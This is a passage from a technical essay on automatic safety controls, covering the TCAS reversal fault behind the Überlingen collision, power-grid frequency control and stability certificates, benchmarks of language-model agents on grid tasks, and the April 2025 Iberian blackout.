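From 15:54:51 to 15:55:06, the two aircraft's recorded heights stayed within 100 feet of each other. At the last moment the DC-10's pilots pulled up and the 747's crew dived. The 747 passed about 130 feet below, according to ACAS II Bulletin's *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022), and the manoeuvre injured 100 people on board.

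The 747's captain, who could see the DC-10, disobeyed the TCAS instruction to climb because he thought the controller had the whole traffic picture and feared that climbing with so little thrust might stall the aircraft. When investigators tried the climb in a simulator, the aircraft remained stable and reached about 37,800 feet by the time the two would have passed. This counts against the idea that a general agent would cope better with surprises. The captain used knowledge about engines and controllers that TCAS lacked, and still chose the dangerous direction. A better reasoner might have chosen correctly, but it would have had only seconds, and the DC-10's safety depended on the 747 following the manoeuvre that the two aircraft's TCAS units had coordinated.

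Of the two accidents, only Überlingen involved the reversal fault in version 7.0. EUROCONTROL's 2012 briefing lists Yaizu as an accident to which the fault contributed, but both aircraft at Yaizu had version 6.04a, which could not reverse an advisory against another TCAS aircraft at any height difference. Yaizu is therefore evidence that reversals were needed.

### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

Seventeen months later, a Boeing 757 freighter and a Tupolev 154 carrying 69 people were both at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, under Zurich air traffic control. Both aircraft had TCAS version 7.0. The times below are from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigation bureau.

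| Time (UTC) | Boeing 757 | Tupolev 154 | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic | |
| 21:34:49 | | | Starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS: descend. The crew complies | TCAS: climb. The crew is starting to descend | |
| 21:35:03 | | Continues descending | Repeats the instruction |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS: descend faster | Descending at about 1,900 feet per minute | |
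| 21:35:19 | Reports a TCAS descent | | Does not hear the report |
| 21:35:24 | Still descending | TCAS: climb faster. The crew continues down | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

The controller noticed the conflict too late. He was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Technical work had disabled his visual conflict alert and the direct telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to phone him. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that his employer, Skyguide, was the most widely criticised party in the final report.

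On the Tupolev, the copilot twice pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb. The first time, the captain in charge replied that the controller was guiding them down. The aircraft's flight manual gave conflicting guidance. It described air traffic control's instructions as among the most important protections against collision, but it also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory. None of the crew had practised with TCAS in a simulator.

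The reversal logic could still have saved both aircraft. But eight seconds before the collision, they were descending at almost the same rate and were less than 100 feet apart in height, and version 7.0 would not reverse in that situation. BFU's equipment records also show that the Tupolev had the lower transponder address, so the priority rule favoured the aircraft whose crew was disobeying.

Suppose TCAS had issued the Boeing an order to climb at 21:35:10 instead of an order to descend faster. EUROCONTROL expects pilots to respond to a reversal within 2.5 seconds. With an acceleration of a quarter of g, it takes about six more seconds to turn a descent of 1,500 feet per minute into a climb at the same rate. By 21:35:32 the Boeing would have been about 270 feet higher than at 21:35:10, and the Tupolev would have lost more than 800 feet, so they would have missed each other by roughly 1,000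 feet.

The BFU's stated causes are the controller's late reaction, the Tupolev crew's descent, contradictory rules on TCAS and poor management in Zurich. They don't include the reversal logic. This seems a fair account of how the two aircraft got into danger, but the reversal fault removed the last protection that didn't depend on the Tupolev crew changing its mind.

### Fifteen years from warning to retrofit

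The fault had been on record for over two years at the time of the Überlingen collision. The first working paper from a EUROCONTROL-sponsored project to monitor version 7.0 described it in April 2000. But hardly anyone was left in the United States to fix it. The FAA had phased out its TCAS office after releasing version 7.0, and the research organisation MITRE had stopped developing the logic. RTCA, which sets US avionics standards, dissolved the responsible committee in the summer of 2001. It reconvened the committee after a Lincoln Laboratory engineer and an FAA certification official lobbied for its return, but American laboratories could not begin analysing Europe's proposed repair until April 2004.

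Part of the remedy was a change to rules rather than software, because a vertical chase between two TCAS aircraft occurs only if a crew disobeys TCAS. Eleven days after Überlingen, the Japanese investigators completed their report on Yaizu. They asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, to give TCAS orders precedence over controllers' instructions (Fullbrook, 2002). ICAO later changed its rules accordingly.

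The software took much longer. EUROCONTROL began a repair project in January 2003, and the change proposal, CP112E, was ready in July 2004. It added a check on whether each crew was complying and allowed reversals within the 100-foot margin. The path from the first warning to the retrofit deadline had five stages:

| Period | Months | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 2000 to July 2004 | 51 | From the first warning to CP112E |
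| July 2004 to February 2007 | 31 | Testing and revising CP112E |
| February 2007 to June 2008 | 16 | Adding other changes and publishing the US standard for version 7.1 |
| June 2008 to March 2012 | 45 | Approvals and rule-making, until new aircraft in Europe needed 7.1 |
| March 2012 to December 2015 | 45 | Retrofitting existing aircraft in Europe |

Even the published standard contained an error. It described the logic in two forms, and AeroSafety World's *Separation Anxiety* (2009) reports that the two forms gave different advice in a simulated encounter with more than two aircraft. Correcting the error delayed the approvals.

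EUROCONTROL pressed for a fast retrofit. A study it sponsored put the risk from version 7.0 at one mid-air collision over Europe every three years, more than 25 times the tolerable rate, Flight International reported. Version 7.1 would lengthen the interval to 12 years. These figures combine the reversal fault with a second fault, the ambiguous order "adjust vertical speed, adjust", so they don't show how much of the risk came from reversals alone. The order always meant slowing a climb or descent, but some pilots sped up instead, and version 7.1 replaced it with "level off, level off". The study also found eight other European cases of the reversal problem in about five years.

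American simulations made the upgrade look less urgent. Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, simulated 500,000 encounters based on US radar data. When one crew ignored its advisory, the near-collision risk was 9.85% of the risk without TCAS under version 7.0, and 9.61% under version 7.1. Aircraft in US encounters are more often in level flight than those in Europe, which makes the encounters easier for TCAS to resolve. The FAA's representative at ICAO argued in December 2008 that it was too early to set dates for a worldwide mandate, citing uncertainty about the hardware changes needed and differences in risk.

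European specialists had proposed deadlines of November 2010 for new aircraft and March 2013 for existing ones. The final European deadlines were 15 and 32 months later, and ICAO's worldwide deadlines were later still, in January 2014 and January 2017. At least one manufacturer, ACSS, already had US and European approval for its upgrade while the European deadlines were still a proposal, according to Flight International.

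### Repairs that caused new failures

CP112E took 31 months to revise partly because the rules interacted. Chludzinski writes that a fix for one type of encounter often made others unexpectedly worse. One part of CP112E was meant to prevent reversals that came too late to help. In simulation it reduced safety when both pilots complied, so the designers removed it in 2006. Another revision would have checked compliance in a different time window. It helped in some encounters but caused problems in significantly more, so they dropped it too.

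The final version still involved a trade. Lincoln Laboratory compared versions 7.0 and 7.1 using about 8.4 million simulated encounters, many of them timed to be as difficult as possible for TCAS:

| Encounter | Near collisions 7.1 prevented | New near collisions with 7.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One of two TCAS crews ignores its advisory | 648 | 40 |
| The other aircraft has no TCAS | 223 | 18 |
| Both TCAS crews comply | 0 | 23 |

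In most of the 23 new failures, TCAS had told an aircraft climbing or descending at 5,000 feet per minute to go the other way. The aircraft needs time to change direction, and TCAS's estimate of its motion lags behind. For a few seconds the encounter looked like a vertical chase, so the new rule triggered an unnecessary reversal. Chludzinski judged this acceptable because 21 of the cases required a rare combination of equipment. The counts come from deliberately hard encounters, so they don't give the odds of failure in ordinary traffic.

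### Which delays a computed table would remove

Developing and revising the rule took about 49 of the 188 months, counting from the start of the repair project in 2003. This is the part that recomputing a table, as in ACAS X, could shorten. Engineers would add pilots who disobey instructions to the model, and the optimisation would cover all the modelled encounters together, so engineers would not have to add exceptions one at a time.

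It would not guarantee a good answer. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou found advisories missing from an early ACAS X table and traced the problem to the table's costs. The advisories were missing when the aircraft were within 100 feet of each other in height, close to where version 7.0 failed. Correcting a cost and recomputing the table is quick, but it can change the advice anywhere in the table, so engineers would have to repeat simulations like Lincoln Laboratory's.

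The other 139 months were spent mostly on getting people to act on the warning, agreeing on a standard, certifying equipment and updating aircraft. Using a computed table doesn't avoid these steps, as the slow arrival of ACAS X in airliners shows. A general agent would have to go through them too, and its developers would have far more behaviour to test before each update.

But the steps can take less time. Engineers discovered a different safety problem, known as the Seattle encounter, shortly after version 6.04 appeared in late 1992. The FAA required every TCAS installation to have the repaired version, 6.04a, by the end of 1994. TCAS had hand-written rules and needed a retrofit then too, but the FAA had an office responsible for it.

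## Power-grid balancing: fast control under changing physics

A power grid's physics can change in a single morning as solar panels take over from steam turbines, and its controllers still have to react within seconds. Airliners, by contrast, climb and descend much as they did when engineers designed TCAS.

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so generators have to produce electricity at the moment customers use it. In a conventional power station, a turbine drives a heavy rotor. All the rotors on a grid turn in step, and their speed sets the grid's frequency, which is normally 50 Hz in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. When a power station fails, the other rotors briefly cover the shortage by giving up some of their kinetic energy, which slows them and lowers the frequency. If the frequency falls too far, more generators disconnect to avoid damage, and the shortage gets worse. To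 prevent this, relays in continental Europe start cutting off customers at 49 Hz.

### How fast the frequency falls

The *swing equation* gives the rate of change. For a whole grid, its simplest form is:

df/dt = f₀ × ΔP / (2H)

Here f₀ is the normal frequency and ΔP is the imbalance as a share of the grid's total power, which is negative in a shortage. H is the *inertia constant*, the number of seconds the energy in the rotors could power the whole grid.

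If a 50 Hz grid loses 3% of its supply when H is 5 seconds, the rotors lose 0.03/5, or 0.6%, of their kinetic energy in the first second. Because kinetic energy depends on the square of speed, the speed falls by only about half that percentage, 0.3%, and the frequency by 0.15 Hz. With no response, the frequency would reach 49.2 Hz in a little over 5 seconds. If H is 2 seconds, it would fall by 0.375 Hz per second and reach 49.2 Hz in about 2 seconds.

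H varies because solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines feed the grid through *inverters*, electronic converters that have no rotor turning in step with those of the grid's conventional generators. H tends to be lower in hours when more power comes through inverters.

### Four layers of response

Inertia only slows the fall. Three further layers stop it and repair the damage.

| Layer | Timescale | What happens | Could people do it with a predictor's advice? |
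|---|---|---|---|
| Inertia | Immediate | Rotors slow down and release energy | There is nothing to decide |
| Droop response | About a second to half a minute | Each generator or battery adjusts its own output to the frequency | No, there is too little time |
| Automatic generation control | Seconds to minutes | A central computer adjusts the targets of many power stations | No, there are too many adjustments |
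| Dispatch | Minutes to hours | People and optimisation programs choose which stations run | Mostly yes |

In *droop response*, each generator raises its output in proportion to the fall in frequency. With a typical setting of 5%, a 5% fall (2.5 Hz on a 50 Hz grid) would take a generator from zero to full output. If every generator had room to increase its output, a 3% shortage of power would lower the frequency by 3% of 2.5 Hz, or 0.075 Hz. If only a quarter of the capacity could respond, the frequency would settle 0.3 Hz below normal. The generators share the work without communicating because they all measure the same frequency.

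Droop stops the fall but doesn't reverse it, since a generator keeps up its extra output only while the frequency stays low. *Automatic generation control* removes the remaining error. Every few seconds, a central computer adjusts the power stations' output targets until the frequency is back to normal.

Droop control therefore belongs to the residual autonomy because it must act faster than people can, and automatic generation control does because it requires more adjustments than people could make. Narrow controllers already do both jobs, and the droop rule needs little more than one multiplication. A general agent that took three seconds to respond would be too late on the low-inertia grid described above. It is harder to show that thousands of these simple rules work together on a grid whose physics keeps changing.

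### A guarantee that depends on inertia

A specification might require that the frequency never fall below 49.2 Hz after a loss of up to 3%. Suppose the generators start responding after 1 second, then increase their output steadily until they have replaced the full loss 7 seconds after the failure. This has the same effect as a full shortage lasting 4 seconds (the first second plus half of the next six). When H is 5 seconds, the frequency falls by 4 × 0.15 = 0.6 Hz, which meets the specification. When H is 2 seconds, it falls by 4 × 0.375 = 1.5 Hz, well past the point where customers lose power. The controller is the same in both cases, but its guarantee holds only while H is at least 3.75 seconds.

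Faster equipment is one remedy. If batteries started responding after 0.2 seconds and replaced the lost supply within 1 second, the frequency would fall by only about 0.23 Hz, even with H at 2. Some inverters can also imitate a rotor by running software that contains a version of the swing equation, with a *virtual inertia* that engineers choose.

Operators can also keep enough heavy rotors turning for the assumption to hold, even when solar power would be cheaper. This lets them partly choose, an hour or a day ahead, the physical conditions their fast controllers will face. Aviation has no equivalent, because nobody can stop an intruding aircraft from turning. A predictor would be useful for grid planning, because people have time to act on forecasts of tomorrow's inertia and the largest loss to plan for.

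### Energy as a certificate

The calculation so far treats the grid as one rotor, but generators push and pull on each other through the lines, and a fault can throw some of them out of step. To prove that this won't happen, engineers look for a certificate called a *Lyapunov function*, which works like height in a bowl. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a function V that is zero at the state where the system should settle, is positive everywhere else in the region of interest, and never increases as the system moves.

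For one generator connected to a very large grid, energy is such a function. Let δ be the angle by which the rotor leads the grid and ω its excess speed, so that δ changes at the rate ω. Han, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis*, give a swing equation for each generator in a network. For a single machine it reduces to:

M dω/dt = P − Dω − b sin δ

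M is the rotor's inertia, P the power from the turbine, D the damping and b sin δ the power that flows out into the grid. The energy, measured from the resting angle δ₀, is:

V = ½Mω² − P(δ − δ₀) − b(cos δ − cos δ₀)

The energy changes at the rate Mω dω/dt − Pω + bω sin δ. Substituting the swing equation reduces this to −Dω², which is never positive. The energy can stay constant only while ω is zero, and ω stays at zero only where the forces balance.

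With P = 1 and b = 2, the generator rests at 30°, where 2 sin δ = 1. The forces also balance at 150°, the rim of the bowl, where V is about 1.37. If a fault leaves the generator inside the bowl with less energy than that, it can't get over the rim and damping brings it back to 30°, so checking the energy against this limit replaces simulating every possible fault.

Similar formulas exist for whole grids, but Han and colleagues point out that they usually rely on assumptions such as lossless lines, and that they reject many disturbances the grid would survive. Researchers have therefore started training neural networks to produce better functions. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020) describes the basic loop, in which the network learns from sample states and a solver then searches the whole region for any state that violates a condition. If the solver finds one, that state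 is added to the training data and training resumes. If the solver proves that there is none, V is a certificate, and the proof doesn't depend on trusting the network.

The check can be very slow. Yarbrough and colleagues proved that it is co-NP-complete for a common type of network, so no known method is fast in every case. Their program splits the state space into regions where the network is linear and checks each one separately, much as verifiers do for collision avoidance networks. In tests, none of which involved a power grid, it certified a ten-variable epidemic model in 77 seconds but took 53 minutes on a four-variable robot arm.

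### From two generators to a continental network

*Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2025) reports a neural Lyapunov function for a two-generator system that can be described with four variables. An older solver hadn't finished checking the function after seven days, so the work relied on a newer, more efficient verifier.

Another way to check V is to test it at the points of a mesh and use a limit on how fast it can change to cover the gaps between them. *Lipschitz-Guided Machine Learning Framework for Accelerating Transient Stability Analysis* (2026) does this for railway power supplies. But a mesh with 100 points per variable has 100 million points for four variables and 10²⁰ for ten, so a finer mesh won't make this check workable for a national grid.

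Han and colleagues get further by building V from reusable parts. They train nine small neural networks, one for each type of line, *bus* (a node where lines, generators or customers connect) and pair of buses. The total energy is the sum of the outputs, so the same nine networks can describe a grid of any size. A solver checked the result for small grids, starting with layouts of 6 to 15 buses. For larger grids, Han and colleagues relied on sampling, with up to 100 million samples for each grid of 200 buses or more. They also simulated 1,000 faults on each of four standard test grids, the largest with 118 buses, and the function met its conditions within a small tolerance.

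They argue that with proofs for enough small grids, plus samples from larger ones, the guarantee almost certainly holds for the larger grids too. That seems a reasonable bet because small and large grids are made of the same parts. But it isn't a proof, because a violation could depend on an interaction that occurs only in a large network.

Stability can also be certified without neural networks. In *Compositional and Equilibrium-Free Stability Certification for Power Systems*, Yang, Su and colleagues (2025) check each device separately and then test one condition on how the network connects them. They applied this method to a 118-bus test grid after replacing half of its synchronous machines with inverters. The method is conservative. On a 9-bus grid, the certificate covered loads from 21% below normal to 20% above, while a conventional analysis found the grid stable from 40% below to 80%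 above. On a 39-bus grid, it covered loads from about 15% below to 16% above. Demand in many countries varies by more than that in a day, so an operator would probably need several certificates and a way to switch between them.

In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) certified a model with the layout of a 13,659-bus transmission network in about 13 minutes. They used a *barrier certificate*, which proves that a system never enters an unsafe set of states. The thermostat's temperature band was a simple example. Their method applies to *monotone* systems, in which raising a starting value can never lower a later one. Any path that starts inside a box of states therefore stays between the paths that start from its lowest and highest corners, so checking the corners is enough. Certification took 13,666 simulator queries, while a method that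 ignored monotonicity would have needed at least 2 to the power 13,659.

The grid model has one variable per bus, an angle, so it leaves out rotor speeds and inertia. A real rotor isn't monotone, because the further it gets ahead, the harder the grid pulls it back, and it overshoots. Alavi and colleagues note that any system can be rewritten as part of a larger monotone one, but their grid tests don't do this. They have shown that a proof can scale to a continent-sized grid, but only in a model without the physics that makes frequency control difficult.

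### When the network changes

Grid operators often switch lines in and out of service. According to Han and colleagues, an ordinary neural Lyapunov function may remain valid when settings change but becomes invalid after any change to the grid's layout. If so, each switching operation would leave the grid without a stability certificate until someone computed a new one.

Their experiment with *microgrids*, small local networks, gives an idea of what happens if nobody does. They trained a stability test on a 4-bus microgrid and applied it to one with 123 buses. Only 7% of the settings it passed were stable. A test trained on the 123-bus microgrid did much better, making no errors on two smaller microgrids. When Han and colleagues removed one bus at a time from the large microgrid, the test stayed valid in 40 of 42 cases, which is impressive for a learned method but not reliable enough for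 a guarantee. The test was also very cautious, recognising only about 16% of the stable settings on the microgrid it was trained on.

Certificates made of parts should be easier to maintain. A 2026 survey, *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, describes certifying a large network in one piece as intractable and recommends combining certificates for its subsystems. If engineers connect a new section to a verified network, they may be able to keep the old certificates and check only the addition and its connections. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) shows that this is possible under certain conditions. Maintenance work would then depend on the size of the change rather than the size of the grid.

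### Millions of chargers and heat pumps

Dispatch is mostly a job for people while the grid has a few hundred large power stations. Great Britain expects to connect millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries over the next decade. According to *SAGEflex*, the web page of a University of Oxford research project on controlling these devices, small changes in when they run could provide as much flexibility as several large power plants. But scheduling every device from one centre would take an infeasible amount of computing and communication, so the number condition applies.

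Droop control could help balance the grid by having each charger slow down when the frequency falls. But frequency is the same across the grid, so a charger can't use it to detect an overloaded transformer on its street. A controller that prevents such overloads has to account for local limits, prices, the weather and when the owner needs the car. Uncoordinated devices can also cause trouble when they all respond sensibly to the same signal at once. If a million cars start charging at 7 kW when a cheap tariff begins, they add 7 GW of demand.

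Researchers have therefore turned to *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, in which many controllers learn by trial and error in a simulator. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Energy Networks* (2024) describes a common arrangement in which the controllers train together, with a shared component that estimates how good each action is in each situation, and then each controller acts on its own.

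These are narrow agents, since a charger's controller can do little except change the rate of charging. Proving anything about a million of them is difficult because each may work well alone and still react to the others in a way that makes demand surge back and forth. A proof would also need a model of the people who plug in the cars. None of the certificates above comes close to covering this. The University of Oxford reports that, despite a great deal of research, grid operators and the companies that pool small devices have not adopted the method because it lacks safety guarantees.

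SAGEflex is an attempt to supply those guarantees. Thomas Morstyn and Jakob Foerster at Oxford lead the project, which is part of Safeguarded AI, a British government-funded programme on checking AI systems before use. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, a page from Morstyn's laboratory, lists three objectives: a set of test problems of increasing size and complexity, a software platform for training and comparing controllers, and an extension connecting the platform to the programme's checking process. The results for 2026 include a method for coordinating large numbers of devices within the network's limits. In another project, a learned controller capped the power of processors in an AI data centre to support the grid's frequency, which is the job of the droop layer. The listed results don't yet include a safety guarantee for a large population of devices.

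### Language-model agents as grid engineers

In grid work, general agents have mainly assisted with engineering studies. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) tested three agents on 41 types of task, including restoring service after a fault and finding the smallest share of conventional generators that still provides enough inertia. A program checked each answer by recomputing the physics, without using the agent's explanation, because a well-written plan can still cut power to the wrong street. The strongest agents scored close to the maximum, and a smaller open-weight model did worse.

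The problems were compact, however. About half of the checks used simplified models, and none ran a full grid simulator. At least one checking program also had a bug, which Trashchenkov found by looking for faults in tasks that every agent failed. The scores are good evidence that leading agents know textbook power engineering, but weaker evidence that they could run a real control room. Trashchenkov notes that agents in this field are still almost entirely experimental.

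Another benchmark, *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026), tests whether agents can find which pairs of failures among 46 lines and transformers would overload a 39-bus grid most. The agent can roughly rank the 1,035 pairs with quick screening tools, but it may simulate only 80 before it reports the 20 worst. The limit is artificial for a grid this small, but a grid with 10,000 lines has about 50 million pairs, too many to simulate them all.

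Mylonas and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and three open-weight models. The agents differed in how many of the worst pairs they found and in more basic behavior, such as whether they used the available simulations, repeated earlier checks, or submitted a report.

The most serious error is a *false-safe* conclusion, where an agent treats a dangerous case as safe without evidence. The benchmark measures this harshly. It classes 52 pairs as dangerous but lets an agent report only 20, so even a perfect agent would miss 32 and get a false-safe rate of 62%.

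Ranking outages is a task for a predictor, because it requires estimates that an engineer usually has time to check. The same is true of much of Trashchenkov's benchmark, so high scores on it don't show that the grid needs a machine that acts by itself.

Other systems also propose changes to the grid. GridDebugAgent, from the tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), diagnoses a fault, tries a repair in a simulator, checks the result and repeats if necessary. Its tests use 13 scenarios for each network, including one with no fault, which tests whether the agent would break a healthy grid. It runs on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so agents built on newer models would probably do better.

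*Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) takes a more restrictive approach. The model learns to imitate an optimisation program's decisions about which lines to disconnect, and it must write its own choices in a fixed format that existing grid software can check. It is meant to help operators without replacing that software. The check resembles the gate in the Scientist AI design, but it uses a known physical model instead of a predictor.

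Agents that run people's homes have less supervision. *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators* (2026) tested language-model agents in a set of power-outage scenarios and reached the conclusion in its title. Unpredictability is a minor nuisance in one house, but it could matter much more if the same model controlled the heating and car chargers in a hundred thousand houses, because the agents' mistakes might coincide.

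### Restarting a grid after a blackout

Restoring power after a blackout looks more like work for a general agent than any other grid task. Only some power stations can start without outside electricity. Operators start one of these, energise a line, connect some customers, and use the power to start other stations. This produces several small islands of working grid, which the operators join once their frequencies match.

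Each step can undo the previous ones. If an island with an inertia constant of 4 seconds connects load equal to 5% of its capacity, its frequency falls by about 0.3 Hz per second until its generators respond. The size of each added load is also uncertain, because after a few cold hours without power every heater and refrigerator in a town may switch on together. Operators also may not know which equipment the original failure damaged.

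It would be hard to compute a controller in advance for every condition a grid might face. A grid with 100 switches has about 10³⁰ possible configurations, even without storm damage or a cyberattack. Operators deal with this variety through procedures. *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators* describes them as following a standardised process for outages, whether caused by natural disasters, cascading failures or security breaches. A written procedure does not amount to a formal specification, since people can notice when a step no longer makes sense and change it. A general agent might be able to do that too, unlike a table of switch positions.

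Restoring power after a blackout is the hardest part of the job for a narrow controller, but it also least needs a machine to act alone, because it usually takes hours. Han and colleagues put the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal at nearly ten hours. In that time, people can use a predictor to estimate how much power the next district will draw, or whether a line is likely to have survived, and then decide for themselves. Droop control handles the part that can't wait, which is keeping each island's frequency steady while customers reconnect.

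This depends on people being able to reach the equipment. If the blackout also takes down the phone and data networks, a substation may be out of contact for hours, and a crew has to drive there. An agent at the substation could then save a lot of time, but it would be switching high-voltage lines while nobody could see what it was doing or stop it.

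## The Iberian blackout of April 2025: how separate automatic controls interacted

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal lost electricity, some for as long as 16 hours, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Spain had enough power and had been exporting about 5 GW. The voltage rose too high, power stations disconnected automatically to protect themselves, and each disconnection pushed the voltage higher. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, calls it the first blackout of this kind in Europe. Several of the automatic controls involved worked as their owners had set them to.

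### Voltage and reactive power

In an alternating-current grid, some energy flows back and forth between power stations and the electric and magnetic fields around lines and machines without doing any work. Engineers call this *reactive power* and measure it in megavars (Mvar). Equipment that supplies reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. A high-voltage line supplies reactive power whenever it is switched on and absorbs more of it as the line's current grows, so a lightly loaded line raises the voltage. Unlike frequency, voltage differs from place to place, so a surplus of reactive power in southern Spain has to be absorbed by equipment there.

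Spain relied on conventional power stations to continuously adjust how much reactive power they absorbed. Operators could also switch *shunt reactors*, large coils that absorb reactive power, on and off by hand. Most wind and solar plants ran at a *fixed power factor*, meaning they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant producing 100 MW absorbs about 20 Mvar. If its output halves, so does its absorption, and the voltage rises.

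### From oscillation to collapse

ENTSO-E and Power Magazine give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Power and voltage in Iberia oscillate at 0.63 Hz |
| 12:19–12:22 | Iberia swings against the rest of the European grid at 0.2 Hz |
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants cut output by about 500 MW, and voltages climb |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects 355 MW of generation |
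| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects, and the grid collapses |

In its own report, *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica suspects that a faulty controller at one solar plant in Badajoz caused the first oscillation. Oscillations can grow until they break a grid apart, so the operators made damping them the priority. They reconnected transmission lines and cut scheduled exports to France from 2,300 MW to 1,000 MW and to Portugal from 2,545 MW to 2,000 MW.

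The oscillations died down, but the grid now had more lines carrying less power, which raised the voltage. Much of the cut in exports came from southern solar plants because they had made the cheapest offers, and they absorbed less reactive power as their output fell. The operators had also switched off shunt reactors because the oscillations had lowered the voltage on the 400 kV network to about 375 kV in places. They began switching reactors back on at 12:22, but by 12:32 only about 58% of reactor capacity was in use. They also ordered a gas-fired power station in Andalusia to start, which would have taken an hour and a half.

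The 500 MW cut after 12:32 removed roughly 100 Mvar of absorption, as Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate. The Granada disconnection removed another 165 Mvar at once, and the voltage there jumped from about 418 kV to 424 kV. Albustami and Taha describe the spread of such a cascade with a ratio, which in its simplest form is:

K = (voltage rise caused by one disconnection) / (margin left before the next plant disconnects)

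A 6 kV voltage rise disconnects a plant with 4 kV of margin left, but not one with 10 kV left. Voltage control can stop the chain of disconnections only if it acts before the next plant's protection does. The three waves of disconnections removed about 2,000 MW of generation in 21 seconds.

### Settings that made sense separately

| Control | Reason for the setting | Effect on 28 April |
|---|---|---|
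| Fixed power factor at wind and solar plants | Spanish rules required it | Absorption fell whenever output fell |
| Tap changers, which adjust a transformer's voltage ratio | A delay, typically 10 to 60 seconds, prevents constant switching | Voltage inside some plants rose faster than the tap changers could correct |
| Overvoltage protection at plants | High voltage damages equipment | It removed plants that were holding the voltage down |
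| Disconnecting pumps and customers at low frequency | This restores the balance when supply is short | Less demand raised the voltage further |
| Constant power on the direct-current link | This helps damp oscillations | Spain kept sending 1,000 MW to France while its own grid was failing |

According to ENTSO-E's expert panel, the disconnection of pumps and customers worked as designed, but it was designed for a shortage of generation. More capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade, whereas more inertia would not have prevented the loss of synchronism in the panel's simulations.

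Spain allowed its 400 kV network to reach 435 kV, while some older plants only had to stay connected up to 435 kV. A grid operator and a plant owner could therefore both obey the rules and leave no margin between the highest permitted voltage and the voltage above which the plant could disconnect.

Other equipment broke the rules. The panel found that some protection systems disconnected plants at voltages below the required threshold, or disconnected them instantly when they should have waited. Several large conventional generators met their reactive power targets less than 75% of the time.

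The Granada disconnection is harder to classify. Red Eléctrica calls it incorrect because the voltage at the connection to the 400 kV grid was within limits. In its *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), the American electricity research institute EPRI says the voltage most likely rose too fast for the tap changers and became too high on the 220 kV side of the transformer. Both can be right, because the limit applied to the voltage on one side of the transformer and the protection measured it on the other.

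### The dispute over responsibility

Red Eléctrica blames power companies whose conventional generators failed to absorb enough reactive power, and plants that disconnected when they shouldn't have. Red Eléctrica's *The SO presents its report* (2025) explains that the operator had scheduled generators for voltage control the day before the blackout, assuming that all of them would comply with the rules.

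Spain's energy minister, Sara Aagesen, put part of the blame on that schedule. According to pv magazine, she said the operator had enough generation available but did not schedule all it needed to control high voltage. The government's committee also criticised the generators. APD's *Blackout of 28-A* summarises the committee's position as being that the operator scheduled too little capacity, the plants delivered too little, or both.

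EPRI's review, which the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, highlights that Red Eléctrica didn't schedule a replacement when one of two generators chosen to control voltage in the south-west became unavailable the night before the blackout. That left fewer large generators controlling voltage than on any other day in 2025. EPRI states that it does not assign blame. Renewable energy associations point out, in a statement carried by Strategic Energy, that the law did not allow their plants to help control voltage at the time.

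These accounts are mostly compatible. A larger reserve would have made up for the generators that underperformed, and better performance from those generators might have made the small reserve sufficient. ENTSO-E's panel had no mandate to determine liability. A year after the blackout, Diari Catalunya's *One Year Since the Great Blackout* reported that the Spanish regulator had opened about fifty disciplinary cases against Red Eléctrica, Endesa, Iberdrola and Naturgy.

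### Proving that two controllers work together

Red Eléctrica's schedule depended on generators complying with the rules, and the plants' protection was harmless only while the grid kept the voltage in range. Albustami and Taha note that the operator assessed conventional generators' performance only afterwards, for payments and monthly reports. A proof about any one controller would have had the same weakness if it assumed, without checking, that the others worked as required.

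*Assume-guarantee reasoning* makes those assumptions explicit. Each controller has a contract that states what it guarantees if its surroundings meet certain assumptions. Engineers prove separately that each controller meets its contract, then prove that the other controllers' guarantees satisfy that contract's assumptions.

Suppose two solar plants, A and B, share a line. With both online, the voltage is 426 kV, plus or minus a disturbance of up to 6 kV. Each plant that disconnects raises the voltage by 8 kV. Once a second, each plant's controller reads the voltage and disconnects the plant if the reading is above 435 kV.

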